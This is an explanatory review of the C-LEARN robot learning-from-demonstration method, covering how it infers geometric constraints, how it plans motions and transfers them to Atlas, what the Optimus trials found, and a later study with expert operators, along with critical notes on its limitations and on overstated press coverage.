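# C-LEARN: Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and Julie Shah's method for teaching robots geometric constraints by demonstration

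## The problem Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah set out to solve

C-LEARN is a method for teaching robots by example to handle objects. Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented it in their paper *C-LEARN* (2017) at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The C stands for "constraints", the geometric conditions a movement must meet for a task to succeed, such as keeping a tray level or pulling a rod straight out of its tube. A person first shows the robot several times how to reach for and grasp each kind of object, then demonstrates a whole task once. The software turns these examples into a sequence of key positions with constraints attached, and a separate program works out movements that satisfy them.

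Pérez-D'Arpino was Shah's doctoral student and joined her group in 2012. From 2012 to 2015 she was also on Team MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US defense agency's contest in which teams remotely operated robots in disaster-response tasks. C-LEARN addresses a problem that comes from this kind of work.

### Joint by joint

A bomb-disposal technician who works through a robot stands well away from the device and controls the machine remotely. In 2017 that usually meant moving one joint at a time, according to *Learning How to Plan for Multi-Step Manipulation in Collaborative Robotics*, a poster abstract that Pérez-D'Arpino published as D'Arpino (2017). This is slow because an operator who wants the hand to go forward and down has to work out which combination of shoulder, elbow and wrist movements will take it there. Optimus, the two-armed robot in the C-LEARN trials, has 16 degrees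 of freedom (independent ways of moving). Pérez-D'Arpino told MIT News, for *Teaching robots to teach other robots*, that "something as simple as picking up a box could take 20-30 minutes". This was a spoken estimate, and the C-LEARN paper reports no measurement to support it.

Research teams had already moved beyond joint-by-joint control. Several robots in the DARPA contest used shared autonomy, in which the robot proposes motions and a human approves, rejects or corrects them. But as Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah point out, a skilled programmer with robotics experience had to encode the sequence of motions for each task. A bomb expert who knew nothing about robot programming could not add a new task.

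### Learning from demonstration

Learning from demonstration is one way to teach a robot without a programmer. The user shows the robot the task, and software extracts the skill from the examples. The user can perform the task in front of a camera, move the robot's arm by hand, or steer the robot through a joystick or a screen. Calinon explains in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* (2019) that the aim is to let the people who know the task reprogram the robot themselves.

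Replaying a recorded demonstration does not work well, because the object will be somewhere else next time. The common remedy is to demonstrate the task several times under slightly different conditions and look for the parts of the movement that vary little, since those are the parts that matter. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, illustrate this with a robot that has to move a white chess queen two squares forward. The hand starts from different places, so its paths toward the queen differ. Once it holds the piece, the paths run close together, because the queen has to reach one particular square without hitting the neighboring pieces.

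To get a new motion out of this, they fit a Gaussian mixture model to the recordings. One can picture it as a handful of overlapping bell-shaped clouds covering the data, where each data point is a moment in time together with the position at that moment. Gaussian mixture regression then gives the expected position at any time t:

x̂(t) = Σₖ hₖ(t) · [xₖ + sₖ (t − tₖ)]

Cloud k is centered at time tₖ and position xₖ. Its slope sₖ is the covariance of position with time, divided by the variance of time, and hₖ(t) is the probability that cloud k accounts for time t. The new path is therefore a weighted blend of short straight pieces. The regression also gives a covariance at each moment, which measures how widely the demonstrations spread around the path.

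Regression has trouble with tasks like Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's example of extracting a cylinder from a larger cylinder that shares its axis. If a person does this five times and tilts the hand by a degree or two each time, the regression returns the average tilt with a narrow spread around it. That average may be zero or one degree. The model has no term for "these two axes are parallel", so it can't enforce that constraint. More demonstrations only give a more precise estimate of what the person happened to do. The same problem arises when a hand must stay within a plane.

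Researchers who developed the technique were open about this. Calinon and Billard (2009), in *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints in joint space and task space*, describe a task as a set of "loose" constraints, which the robot should satisfy as well as possible within a range that the covariances define. Their controller picks joint velocities w and hand velocities v that minimize

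(w − w\*)ᵀ A (w − w\*) + (v − v\*)ᵀ B (v − v\*), subject to v = Jw

where the starred values come from the regression, A and B are weights, and J is the matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocities. Where the demonstrations agreed closely the weight is large, and deviation costs a lot. It is never forbidden. The one strict condition is v = Jw, which only expresses the fact that the hand goes where the joints take it.

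This works well enough for many tasks. Calinon remarks that dropping a bouillon cube in a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube in a cup, and a statistical model captures that sort of difference. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah complain that the method often depends on first aligning the demonstrations in time, and that a poor choice of the number of clouds can leave the motion too free or too restricted. But their main objection is about guarantees. They argue it from the form of the model, and did not run a Gaussian mixture learner on their own tasks to see how often it would fail.

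### Motion planning

A motion planner is software that computes a path for the robot's joints from a start to a goal, subject to stated conditions. It can search among configurations, where a configuration q specifies the position of every joint. In *Task Space Regions*, Berenson, Srinivasa and Kuffner (2011) write a condition as a function C(q) that equals zero when the robot meets it, and specify the stretch of the path where it applies. A path is valid only if C(q) = 0 at every point of that stretch. This makes the condition a hard constraint, meaning that a smoother or shorter path elsewhere cannot make up for a violation.

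Planning under hard constraints is difficult. If the hand must stay on a line, the configurations that keep it there form a thin surface in a space of many dimensions, and a configuration picked at random will almost never lie on it. The planner of Berenson and colleagues moves a configuration step by step toward the surface until it meets the constraint to within a small error. Other planners, including the one in C-LEARN, treat planning as an optimization problem and adjust a trajectory to lower its cost under the given constraints. By 2017 both kinds of planner could handle robots with many joints.

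Neither kind could come up with the conditions itself. For the cylinder, an expert had to specify which axis of the hand should line up with which axis of the object, between which moments, and with how much tolerance, and then do the same for every other step. A robot might instead learn the conditions from demonstrations, but in 2011 Berenson and colleagues wrote that, for the range of manipulation problems they cared about, it had proved difficult to find a set of examples that covered the tasks, or a robust way to generalize from them.

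Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah wanted demonstrations to supply the conditions and a planner to enforce them.

### The work they built on

Most of the parts of C-LEARN already existed, but describing them requires two terms. The end effector is the part of a robot arm that acts on objects, in this case a three-fingered hand. A pose is a position together with an orientation. Each takes three numbers to specify, so the set of all poses, written SE(3), has six dimensions.

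Berenson and colleagues contributed the task space region, a target pose with a tolerance around it. A region consists of a transform that places it in the world, an offset from there to the hand, and a table of minimum and maximum values for the six dimensions. To carry a glass of water without spilling, one would set the bounds on tilt close to zero and leave the rest wide. Berenson and colleagues meant the regions as simple descriptions of common tasks, and said that a finite set of them cannot fully describe some tasks, such as opening a door while the hand turns around the handle. A region with very tight rotation bounds could in principle express "keep these axes parallel", but it is hard to get bounds that tight from shaky demonstrations.

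The keyframe, a pose marked as an important moment in a task, comes from *Keyframe-based Learning from Demonstration* by Akgun, Cakmak, Jiang and colleagues (2012). Their robot learned skills such as scooping and pouring from a sparse set of points, which software joined with a smooth curve to reproduce the motion. This removes the need for continuous recording, but a point that is useful for redrawing a curve isn't necessarily one where a constraint holds. *An evaluation of GUI and kinesthetic teaching methods for constrained-keyframe skills* by Kurenkov, Akgun and Thomaz (2015) came closer to C-LEARN by attaching position and orientation constraints to the keyframes.

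The year before C-LEARN, Li and Berenson presented a method for learning task space regions from demonstration in *Learning Object Orientation Constraints and Guiding Constraints for Narrow Passages*. They recorded a person doing a task once, such as taking a tire off its hub. Their software then sampled poses around the recorded path, discarded those where the object would collide with something, and fitted regions to the rest. With the learned regions, a planner solved all five test tasks in 50 out of 50 attempts, each within three minutes. Without them, it solved none of the four tire-changing tasks in that time. Li and Berenson noted that with a single demonstration, the software may detect constraints that the task does not have. It did so for the tire, restricting its orientation unnecessarily. C-LEARN instead derives its regions from clusters of keyframes across several demonstrations.

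The remaining idea is to teach a task with many steps in a single demonstration. *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, by Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a system in which a user moved the robot's arms through a task and saved poses along the way. The software stored each pose relative to the nearest object, so that the pose would move with the object, and the user could correct mistakes on a screen. The robot succeeded in 83% of tests across 12 household tasks, with five tests per task, and all ten novices programmed three tasks, in about half an hour on average. But the system could not express a partial requirement. When the robot pushes a book to the edge of a table, only one dimension of the target matters. A constraint could specify that dimension alone, but the user had to specify the whole pose.

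Earlier robotics work had also used relations between axes and surfaces. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah cite Somani and colleagues, who planned assembly motions from the kind of relations found in computer-aided design (CAD) software. In that work, a person had to specify the relations rather than have the robot learn them.

### What the paper claimed

Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah claim three contributions. First, C-LEARN learns an ordered set of explicit geometric constraints from demonstrations. Second, it handles tasks with many steps and any number of end effectors, using both volumetric constraints (task space regions) and CAD constraints, such as parallel or perpendicular axes and motion along a line. Third, it provides "a principled way to transfer skills" to a robot with a different body. Because the learned constraints apply to hands and objects rather than joints, a planner for another robot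 can take the same list, add whatever that robot needs (a legged one must keep its balance) and solve for the new robot's joints.

Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah base this work on a broader thesis, that ordered sets of geometric constraints are a canonical form for the information a robot needs to reproduce a manipulation task. They restrict the thesis to quasi-static settings, in which movements are slow enough to ignore the forces that fast motion creates. This includes lifting a tray but excludes throwing a ball. The thesis is still a strong one, because geometry leaves out how hard to push or grip. They argue for it, but their experiments test four tasks that they chose because of the geometric constraints involved.

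Shah made a broader case to MIT News, saying that conventional programming of robots for real settings is difficult and tedious, and that it would be far more effective to train them more like we train people, "by giving them some basic knowledge and a single demonstration". Learning from that single demonstration depends heavily on the basic knowledge. Pérez-D'Arpino said that people "can't magically learn from a single demonstration" and instead match what they see to what they already know. In C-LEARN, the robot's basic knowledge is a store of earlier demonstrations, several for each object and each way of grasping it.

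The announcement also included comments from Dmitry Berenson, by then at the University of Michigan. He said that having a knowledge base was fairly common but combining it with learning from demonstration was not, and that the combination saved users from starting from scratch with every new task. He welcomed the move from imitating motions to inferring "the principles behind the motion". The Robohub version, *Teaching robots to teach other robots* (2017), correctly describes him as "not involved in the research", but C-LEARN uses the region model he had introduced with Srinivasa and Kuffner, so he was an expert commenting on a paper that extended his own line of work.

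Some of the publicity overstated what the method could do. A person taught one robot, and a planner for the other used the same constraints, although the MIT News headline suggests that one robot taught the other. MIT News also wrote that a robot trained with C-LEARN could take an object out of a tube with an obstacle in the way. The same article lists collision avoidance among the things C-LEARN could not yet handle, and Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah confirm that their planner had no means of avoiding collisions. The constraints would allow a path around the obstacle, but finding it would require a different planner.

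## How C-LEARN learns constraints and plans motions

C-LEARN stores what it learns about reaching and grasping in a knowledge base, and uses this knowledge when the operator demonstrates a whole task. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's example of such a task is pulling a cylinder out of a larger one.

### The knowledge base

Each entry in the knowledge base covers one type of object and one mode, which is a way of approaching and grasping it. Grasping a cylinder from the side and grasping it from above are separate entries. Each entry contains an ordered list of keyframes, each with its own set of constraints.

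The operator gives the demonstrations on a screen. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah used the 3D interface that Team MIT built to control its robot in the DARPA contest. Marion, Fallon and colleagues describe this interface in *Director*. It displays the robot and the objects around it, in simulation or from live sensor data. The operator moves the robot's hand through the scene and marks a keyframe at each pose that matters. Moving the real arm by hand would be more intuitive for a novice, but it requires joints that give way when a person pushes them, and robots for specialized work often lack these.

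Steering on a screen produces noisy, uneven recordings, partly because the operator also has to adjust the 3D view. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah concluded that aligning such recordings in time was not viable. Because the operator marks the keyframes, the software doesn't have to align the recordings or work out where one step ends and the next begins. In a later paper, *Interactive Keyframe Learning (IKL)*, Illandara and Shah point out that the result then depends on how well the operator knows what a good set of keyframes looks like.

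The object's position and orientation change at random between demonstrations. The software records where the hand is relative to the object, so the features the grasp requires should stay nearly constant while others vary.

Suppose an operator demonstrates the side grasp of the inner cylinder seven times, the number Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah used for each object and mode. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. In six demonstrations the operator marks three keyframes: the hand at a distance, the hand close to the cylinder, and the hand in the grasp position. In the seventh the operator skips the distant pose. That makes 20 keyframes, an average of 2.9 per demonstration. The software rounds this to three and sorts the keyframes into three clusters.

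C-LEARN uses k-means clustering. The algorithm places three centers among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. If a task needs two hands, each point includes the positions of both, so the software can also learn movements the hands make together, such as lifting a tray.

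In the example, this should give six distant poses, seven close ones and seven grasps. To order the clusters, the software checks whether each pose came first, second or later in its demonstration, then gives each cluster the most common rank among its poses. Six of the close poses came second and one came first, so their cluster becomes the second step.

Averaging can produce a number of steps that nobody demonstrated. For example, four demonstrations with two keyframes each and three with four each also add up to 20 keyframes, so the software would again look for three clusters. This is a milder version of the problem that Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah see in Gaussian mixture models. They also list only the positions of the hands as features for clustering. If the software really uses no other features, it would probably put two keyframes in the same cluster when the hand is in the same place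 but the wrist is turned differently.

### From clusters to constraints

The software now compares each cluster with a catalog of constraint types.

It adds a task space region if the variance of the poses exceeds a user-set threshold in any dimension. Say the distant poses lie up to 6 cm to either side of their center. The planner may then put the hand anywhere in that range. Berenson and colleagues define how far a pose lies outside a region separately for each of the six dimensions. If dᵢ is the hand's displacement from the center in dimension i, then

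Δᵢ = dᵢ − minᵢ if dᵢ < minᵢ
Δᵢ = dᵢ − maxᵢ if dᵢ > maxᵢ
Δᵢ = 0 otherwise

A pose satisfies the region when all six values are zero. In the example, a hand 8 cm from the center would miss the region by 2 cm. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah do not give a formula for computing these bounds from the spread of a cluster.

For a CAD posture constraint, the software instead compares the hand's three rotations with the object's, and adds the constraint if the variance of the relative rotation is below a second threshold. Suppose the angles between the hand's approach direction and the cylinder's axis at the grasp were 89, 91, 90, 92, 88, 90 and 91 degrees. Their variance is about 1.6 square degrees, so with a threshold of 4, the software would require the hand to be perpendicular to the cylinder. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah compare this to the way CAD software helps a user by locking an object into alignment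 with an axis. A keyframe can have both kinds of constraint, leaving the hand some freedom of position but not of tilt.

However, the paper's rule tests only how much the angle varies, not whether it is close to 0 or 90 degrees. Demonstrations in which the operator always held the hand at 80 degrees would also pass, and the paper does not explain what the software would do then.

The last constraint type in the catalog governs the motion between keyframes. If a CAD posture constraint is active at two consecutive keyframes, the software adds a move-in-line constraint, which requires the hand to travel in a straight line from one target pose to the other without changing its orientation.

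Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah also mention coincident axes and motion within a plane in their introduction, but the detailed catalog has no rule for detecting either. Coincident axes would be the natural constraint for the cylinders, since parallel axes can also lie side by side. The move-in-line constraint can achieve the same thing indirectly, because cylinders that share an axis at the start will still share it if the hand moves along that axis without turning.

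### One demonstration of the task

The single demonstration covers only the task itself, so the robot's knowledge base must already have an entry for each grasp the task uses. In one test task, one hand holds a box by its handle while the other pulls out a cylinder. The operator gives seven demonstrations of each of these two grasps, fourteen in all, before demonstrating the task once. The entries are reusable, so another task with the same grasps would need only one more demonstration.

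The operator marks keyframes again, this time from the first approach to the end of the task. The software compares those for reaching and grasping with the entries in the knowledge base. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah describe the measure as a simple Cartesian distance between keyframes paired in order, which one could write as

D = Σₗ ‖pₗ − cₗ‖

where pₗ is the position of the hand at step l of the demonstration and cₗ is the position in the stored entry. If D is 5 cm for the side grasp and 40 cm for the grasp from above, the software picks the side grasp. It then uses the stored keyframes and constraints in place of the demonstrated ones. A shaky grasp therefore does little harm, as long as the right entry is still the nearest. The paper mentions no maximum distance, so a completely new kind of grasp might simply get the constraints of the least dissimilar old one.

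Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah limit the knowledge base to reaching and grasping because storing every step of every task would be impractical, while a person can quickly demonstrate a grasp several times. They hypothesize that small variants of the basic forms in the knowledge base would suffice for most objects, but testing this was outside the paper's scope.

For everything after the grasp, the software has only the single demonstration. It stores each keyframe relative to the previous one. In standard notation, with a matrix T for each pose of the hand, g for the grasp and p for the pose after pulling, the target in a new scene is

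T′ₚ = T′_g · (T_g⁻¹ · Tₚ)

The matrices in the parentheses come from the demonstration and together give the relative movement, for example 30 cm along the cylinder's axis with no rotation. The matrices with a prime belong to the new scene. If someone turns the box by 40 degrees, the grasp and the direction of the pull turn with it.

This makes the pull sensitive to errors in the grasp. If the robot's hand were tilted 5 degrees from the demonstrated grasp, and the robot measured the next step from that pose, a 30 cm pull would aim for a point 2.6 cm to the side. A strict constraint on the hand's orientation at the grasp therefore also helps with the pull.

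The software also checks which constraints appear to persist from one keyframe to the next. Here the hand has the same orientation before and after the pull, so the software adds a move-in-line constraint, although one example cannot show whether the task needs the line. The ends of the line also come from the demonstration, so if the operator stopped 1 cm to the side of the axis, the line would be off by about 2 degrees. The paper describes no step that would correct this.

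The paper is also not entirely clear about what the later keyframes are relative to. The section on learning tasks describes the previous keyframe as the reference, but the discussion of related work refers to "landmarks", meaning relevant objects. The difference hardly matters for pulling out a cylinder, but it does matter for dropping one into a container. If only the container has moved, the target moves with it if defined relative to the container, but not if defined relative to the grasp.

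### Planning the motion

The planner handles one pair of consecutive keyframes at a time. It looks for a series of joint configurations q₁, …, qₖ that minimizes

Σⱼ [ (q_nom,ⱼ − qⱼ)ᵀ W (q_nom,ⱼ − qⱼ) + q̇ⱼᵀ Wᵥ q̇ⱼ + q̈ⱼᵀ Wₐ q̈ⱼ ]

subject to fᵢ(q₁, …, qₖ) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

The first term penalizes distance from a nominal configuration q_nom. C-LEARN sets q_nom to the robot's configuration at the start of the segment, so the robot changes its posture no more than it has to. The matrix W weights each joint, and the planner tends to move joints with large weights less than the others. The second and third terms are optional and penalize joint velocity q̇ and acceleration q̈, which makes the motion smoother.

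Each of the m inequalities is a condition that the plan must meet. Some concern the robot itself, such as the limits of its joints. The others come from the learned constraints. A task space region has a minimum and a maximum in six dimensions, so it can contribute up to twelve inequalities. One could write the perpendicular constraint as

|a(q) · c| ≤ sin ε

where a(q) is the hand's approach direction, c is the direction of the cylinder's axis, both have length one, and ε is the permitted error. At one degree the right-hand side is 0.017. So even a hard constraint has a tolerance, but a person sets it, and it doesn't depend on how steady the demonstrations were.

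Unlike Calinon and Billard's controller, C-LEARN expresses everything the robot has learned about the task as inequalities, and the cost only affects how the robot moves within those limits.

The solver, SNOPT, starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Such methods find the best solution near the guess, so if the solver fails, a valid motion may still exist elsewhere.

### Transfer to another robot

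C-LEARN transfers a task to another robot by keeping the learned constraints and giving the planner a model of that robot. The new model changes the number of joints, their limits and the function that converts joint angles into hand poses. Atlas, the humanoid robot in the simulated tests, has 28 degrees of freedom, 12 more than Optimus. To keep Atlas balanced, the planner also needs a constraint that holds the robot's center of mass above its support polygon, the area its feet span on the ground.

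The transfer works only if the new robot can hold the objects in the same way. A grasp that suits a three-fingered hand may not suit a two-fingered gripper, even in the same pose. The transfer between Optimus and Atlas probably did not test this, because Optimus has three-fingered Robotiq hands and Team MIT had used the same type on its Atlas in the DARPA contest, according to Marion and colleagues.

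### Preview, approval and correction

The robot can execute the sequence by itself or share the work with an operator. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) describes the shared version in detail. The operator clicks a button, and the planner computes a motion from the current pose to the next keyframe. The interface animates it in the 3D scene as often as the operator likes. If the operator approves the motion, the robot carries it out.

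An operator who rejects the plan can drag a virtual hand to a better pose. The planner computes a motion to that pose, and the operator previews and approves it in the same way. Afterward, the operator can return to the suggestions as long as the "topology" of the task still corresponds to what the robot learned. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues do not define the term. Presumably the suggestions still work if a box has shifted, but a suggestion to pull the cylinder does not work if it has slipped out of the hand.

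Team MIT's operators had approved plans in a similar way during the DARPA contest. The operator may still need some skill when demonstrations replace programmed sequences. Marion and colleagues designed their routine prompts so that anyone on the team could answer them, but found that recovering manually from a failure required training and knowledge of the task.

### What the planner guarantees

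The robot is guaranteed to meet a task's constraints only if the software infers the right constraints, the plan satisfies them, and the robot follows the plan. The planner deals with only the second condition.

The inference is still statistical. If the operator in the example had been less steady, and the angles had a variance of 5 square degrees instead of 1.6, the software would not have required the hand to be perpendicular. Conversely, an operator who keeps the hand level out of habit may teach the robot a constraint that the task doesn't need, and the planner will enforce it as strictly as a correct one. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah acknowledge that the method can produce representations too loose or too tight.

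When the solver succeeds, the plan meets the constraints within their tolerances. The published formula applies the constraints to the k configurations, so the hand could stray slightly from a line between two of them. The paper reports neither the value of k nor the size of such deviations. When the solver fails, it returns the best plan it found and lists the constraints that plan violates. An operator can reject such a plan, but the paper does not specify what the robot does with one when it works alone.

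Even a perfect plan can fail when the robot executes it. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah attribute failures in their trials to Optimus controlling its position less accurately in some parts of its workspace than in others. They also write that the plans for Atlas are "guaranteed to be stable and executable on the real hardware", citing Marion and colleagues. But Marion and colleagues say only that the constraints in the optimization guarantee stability, and that unexpected contacts can still make the execution fail.

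Without collision avoidance, unintended contact is a real concern. The planner does not represent the outer cylinder as an obstacle, so only the learned line keeps the inner cylinder away from the wall, and no constraint keeps the robot's elbow off the box. Team MIT had accepted a similar risk in the contest. Its software could plan around obstacles, but this took 10 to 60 seconds and sometimes produced awkward motions, so the team removed the collision constraints and relied on the operator to inspect each plan. C-LEARN has the same safeguard when an operator previews the motion, but not when the robot works alone.

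Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah also acknowledge that their method does not model articulated objects such as doors. A door handle moves in an arc around the hinge. If the handle is 70 cm from the hinge and the door opens by 60 degrees, a straight line between the handle's start and end positions cuts inside the arc by as much as 9 cm. Additional keyframes would narrow the gap. One of the four test tasks included opening a door, but the stored task contains no hinge. Berenson and colleagues represented a hinge by linking two task space regions in a chain, one for the door's rotation around its hinge and one for the hand's rotation around the handle, but C-LEARN uses only single regions.

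The order of the steps is also fixed. According to MIT News, C-LEARN could not yet plan different sequences of steps for the same task. In her doctoral thesis, *Hybrid learning for multi-step manipulation in collaborative robotics*, Pérez D'Arpino (2019) went on to combine demonstrations with trial and error in simulation. The robot had to assemble blocks into a stable structure. The example specified the shape but not the physics, so the robot searched for its own strategy.

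## What the robot trials and the operator study found

In their 2017 paper, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah tested C-LEARN on a physical robot and in simulation. Three years later, Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah had experts operate the same robot with and without C-LEARN's suggestions.

### Trials with Optimus

In the 2017 paper, Optimus had four tasks resembling work in bomb disposal and manufacturing. The first was to drop a cylinder into a container with one hand. The second was to hold a box by its handle with the right hand while the left pulled out a cylinder. The third was to open a door with one hand and push a button inside with the other. The last was to lift a tray and keep it level, which requires both hands to move at once. Optimus had learned each task from a single demonstration, in addition to the seven demonstrations for each object and mode in its knowledge base.

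The robot attempted each task ten times alone and ten times with an operator, who previewed and approved each motion. The objects started in a different place each time, but always within reach, because driving the robot into position was outside the paper's scope. A camera on the robot located the objects by their April Tags, printed square patterns that software uses to compute an object's position and orientation, so the trials didn't test whether the robot could recognize unmarked objects.

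| Task | Successes alone | Successes with an operator | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a cylinder into a container | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Hold a box and pull out a cylinder | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Open a door and push a button | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| Lift a tray | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Total | 35 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 6 |

The robot succeeded alone in 87.5% of trials. With only 40 trials, the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of that uncertainty, is

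[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 74% to 95%. This treats the 40 trials as alike, although they come from four different tasks. For a single task with 8 successes in 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the trials can't establish that the tray was really easier than the door.

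The interval also doesn't measure how reliably C-LEARN learns. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah write that the method gave the planner the correct keyframe information in every trial. But all trials of a task used the same stored keyframes and constraints, so if these were right in the first trial, they would probably be right in the others. As a test of learning, the experiment has a sample of four tasks. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah don't say who gave the demonstrations, and they don't report repeating the process with new demonstrations or another teacher. A less steady teacher might have produced looser constraints and a lower success rate.

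It is also uncertain why the five trials failed. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah blame the accuracy of the robot's arm control, while MIT News mentions "occasional inaccurate sensor measurements". Better motors or controllers would help with the first problem, and better cameras or markers with the second. The paper doesn't list the cause of each failure.

The robot completed all 40 trials when it worked with an operator. The operator intervened six times, so at least 34 trials (85%) had no intervention. That is close to the robot's success rate without an operator, so errors were probably about as common as before and the operator corrected them with small adjustments. The result is still useful for bomb disposal, where someone will be watching the robot anyway.

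The biggest gap in the trials is that Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah did not compare C-LEARN on the four tasks with another learning method or with a sequence of motions programmed by an expert. Alexandrova and colleagues' 83% can't serve as the comparison, since they used a different robot and household tasks. The trials show that C-LEARN can work on a physical robot, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

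### Transfer to Atlas

For the transfer test, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah gave the planner the tasks Optimus had learned and a model of Atlas. They set up ten scenarios per task, with the objects in different positions, and Atlas completed all 40.

The Atlas test took place in a kinematic simulation, which computes where each part of the robot would be but leaves out forces, so a cylinder can't slip from the hand and a bump can't knock the robot over. The simulated arm also follows the plan exactly, which removes the problem that Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah blamed for Optimus's failures. Atlas's 40 successes against Optimus's 35 therefore don't show that Atlas did better. A fair comparison would use the share of trials in which the planner found a valid motion for Optimus, which the paper does not give separately.

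The simulation supports the geometric part of the claim about transfer. Atlas, a humanoid that had to keep its balance, could meet the stored constraints in 40 different scenes, so they evidently required nothing that only Optimus's arms could do. In Digital Trends' *MIT is developing robots that can learn and pass on skills*, Pérez-D'Arpino compares this to downloading an "app" that adapts to the new robot. She contrasts it with learning a specific path, which the new robot's body might be unable to follow. A good test of that alternative would have been to record the path of Optimus's hand relative to the object and have Atlas's hand follow it. For a simple job like dropping a cylinder into a container, this might have worked just as well.

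The press made much more of the transfer. Despite its headline, MIT News reported that it happened in simulation, but Digital Trends left this out. Gizmodo's *Robots Have Started Teaching Other Robots New Skills* said that by the end of the experiment both robots could open doors, move objects and pull things out of containers, but in the published tests only Optimus did so physically. MIT News also lists a Wired article that described C-LEARN as a glimpse of robots communicating without humans, although no robots communicated with each other in the experiment.

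The paper reported no trials with a new obstacle in the robot's way, so the MIT News example of the blocked tube was untested.

### Plans with constraints removed

To find out what each type of constraint contributes, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah removed some of them and reran the planner with the simulated Atlas on the task of pulling out a cylinder.

Without the CAD posture constraints, Atlas's hands tilted further from the perpendicular as they reached for and grasped the objects. The task space regions allowed this tilt because they included the variation in the demonstrations. With posture constraints but without the CAD trajectory constraints, the planner produced motions that did not accomplish the task. It also failed when it had only task space regions.

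The result for the trajectory constraints makes sense because, without a line to follow, the planner only has to get the hand from one keyframe to the next with little joint movement, and joints naturally move a hand along curves. If an arm turns around a shoulder 70 cm from the hand, and the hand ends up 30 cm from where it started, it is 1.6 cm off the straight line halfway through. That is enough for a cylinder to hit the wall of a close-fitting tube.

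This evidence is a set of pictures of example plans. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah do not report how many plans they generated, how many failed, or by how many degrees the hands tilted. The examples show that the constraints can make the difference between success and failure, but not how often they do. It is also unclear whether the robot could still complete the task with the tilted grasps. ZME Science nevertheless reported that Atlas failed the tasks after researchers deleted information such as the constraint to keep the gripper parallel to an object. It also gave Optimus's successes as 37 instead of 35.

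C-LEARN's rule requires a posture constraint at both ends of a move-in-line constraint, so removing the posture constraints should also remove some of the move-in-line constraints. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah removed the posture constraints from the knowledge base. The line for the pull may have survived because it came from the single demonstration of the task, but they do not explain this.

The experiment shows that the learned line was necessary for this planner, which could not avoid collisions, but not that the task requires it. A planner that treated the outer cylinder as an obstacle would have rejected any path through its wall, so it might have found the straight pull without a learned line. That would not have been easy, because narrow passages are hard for such planners, as Li and Berenson's tire-changing tests showed.

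### Twelve expert operators

The 2017 paper ended with a plan for a user study. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues reported one in 2020, with 12 experts in controlling robots remotely. Six had expertise in bomb disposal, and three of those were professional technicians. They were used to robots with few joints, which they controlled one joint at a time while watching camera images. The other six had operated Atlas for Team MIT in the DARPA contest.

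Each participant used four kinds of control, or conditions, over two days. In none of them could the operator see the robot directly.

| Condition | How the operator moves the robot | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| A: replica arms | Moves a scaled replica of the robot's arms, and the robot copies the movement at once | Four live camera views |
| B: replica arms with 3D view | As in A | Camera views and a live 3D laser scan |
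| C: screen control | Drags virtual hands to a target, then previews and approves the planned motion | As in B |
| D: screen control with suggestions | Previews and approves motions suggested by C-LEARN, or takes over as in C | As in B |

The tasks were the same as in 2017, except that the researchers left out the tray. Every participant had to complete each task twice in each condition, for a total of 288 runs. The order of the conditions varied between participants, and the researchers trained each person before each condition for as long as necessary. Because the protocol called for two successful runs per task, the study compares how quickly and cleanly the experts worked, but not their success rates.

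Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues write that they evaluate the workflow, "but not the capabilities of C-LEARN as a learning model". Participants all received suggestions from the same model, which C-LEARN had learned beforehand, and did not teach the robot themselves. The robot and objects started in the same positions in every run of a task, so the model needed to work in only one layout per task. The task times exclude the time spent demonstrating the grasps and tasks.

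This leaves one of the main claims about C-LEARN untested. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah concluded in 2017 that non-experts could use it to teach robots, and Pérez-D'Arpino repeated in her thesis that it expands what "end users without programming experience" can teach. The operators in the study were experts and only used what the robot had already learned.

#### Speed

The cleanest comparison is between screen control with and without suggestions, because the interface and motion planner are the same and only the source of each motion's goal differs, either C-LEARN or the operator. The suggestions made operators significantly faster in all three tasks and in both groups. Screen control without suggestions was the slowest of the four conditions.

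Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues found no significant difference in time between the suggestions and either version of the replica arms, and they call the times "comparable". But a study with 12 participants can easily miss a moderate difference, so this does not prove that the times were equal. They report no test of practical equality, which would have required choosing a negligible difference in advance, such as 10%, and showing that the true difference was very likely smaller.

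Operators using the replica arms were significantly faster without the 3D view, possibly because adjusting a view on a screen is awkward while holding the controller. The suggestions therefore also can't have been exactly as fast as both versions of the replica arms. The estimated average time with suggestions fell between the two versions for the cylinder tasks and was longer than both for the door and button.

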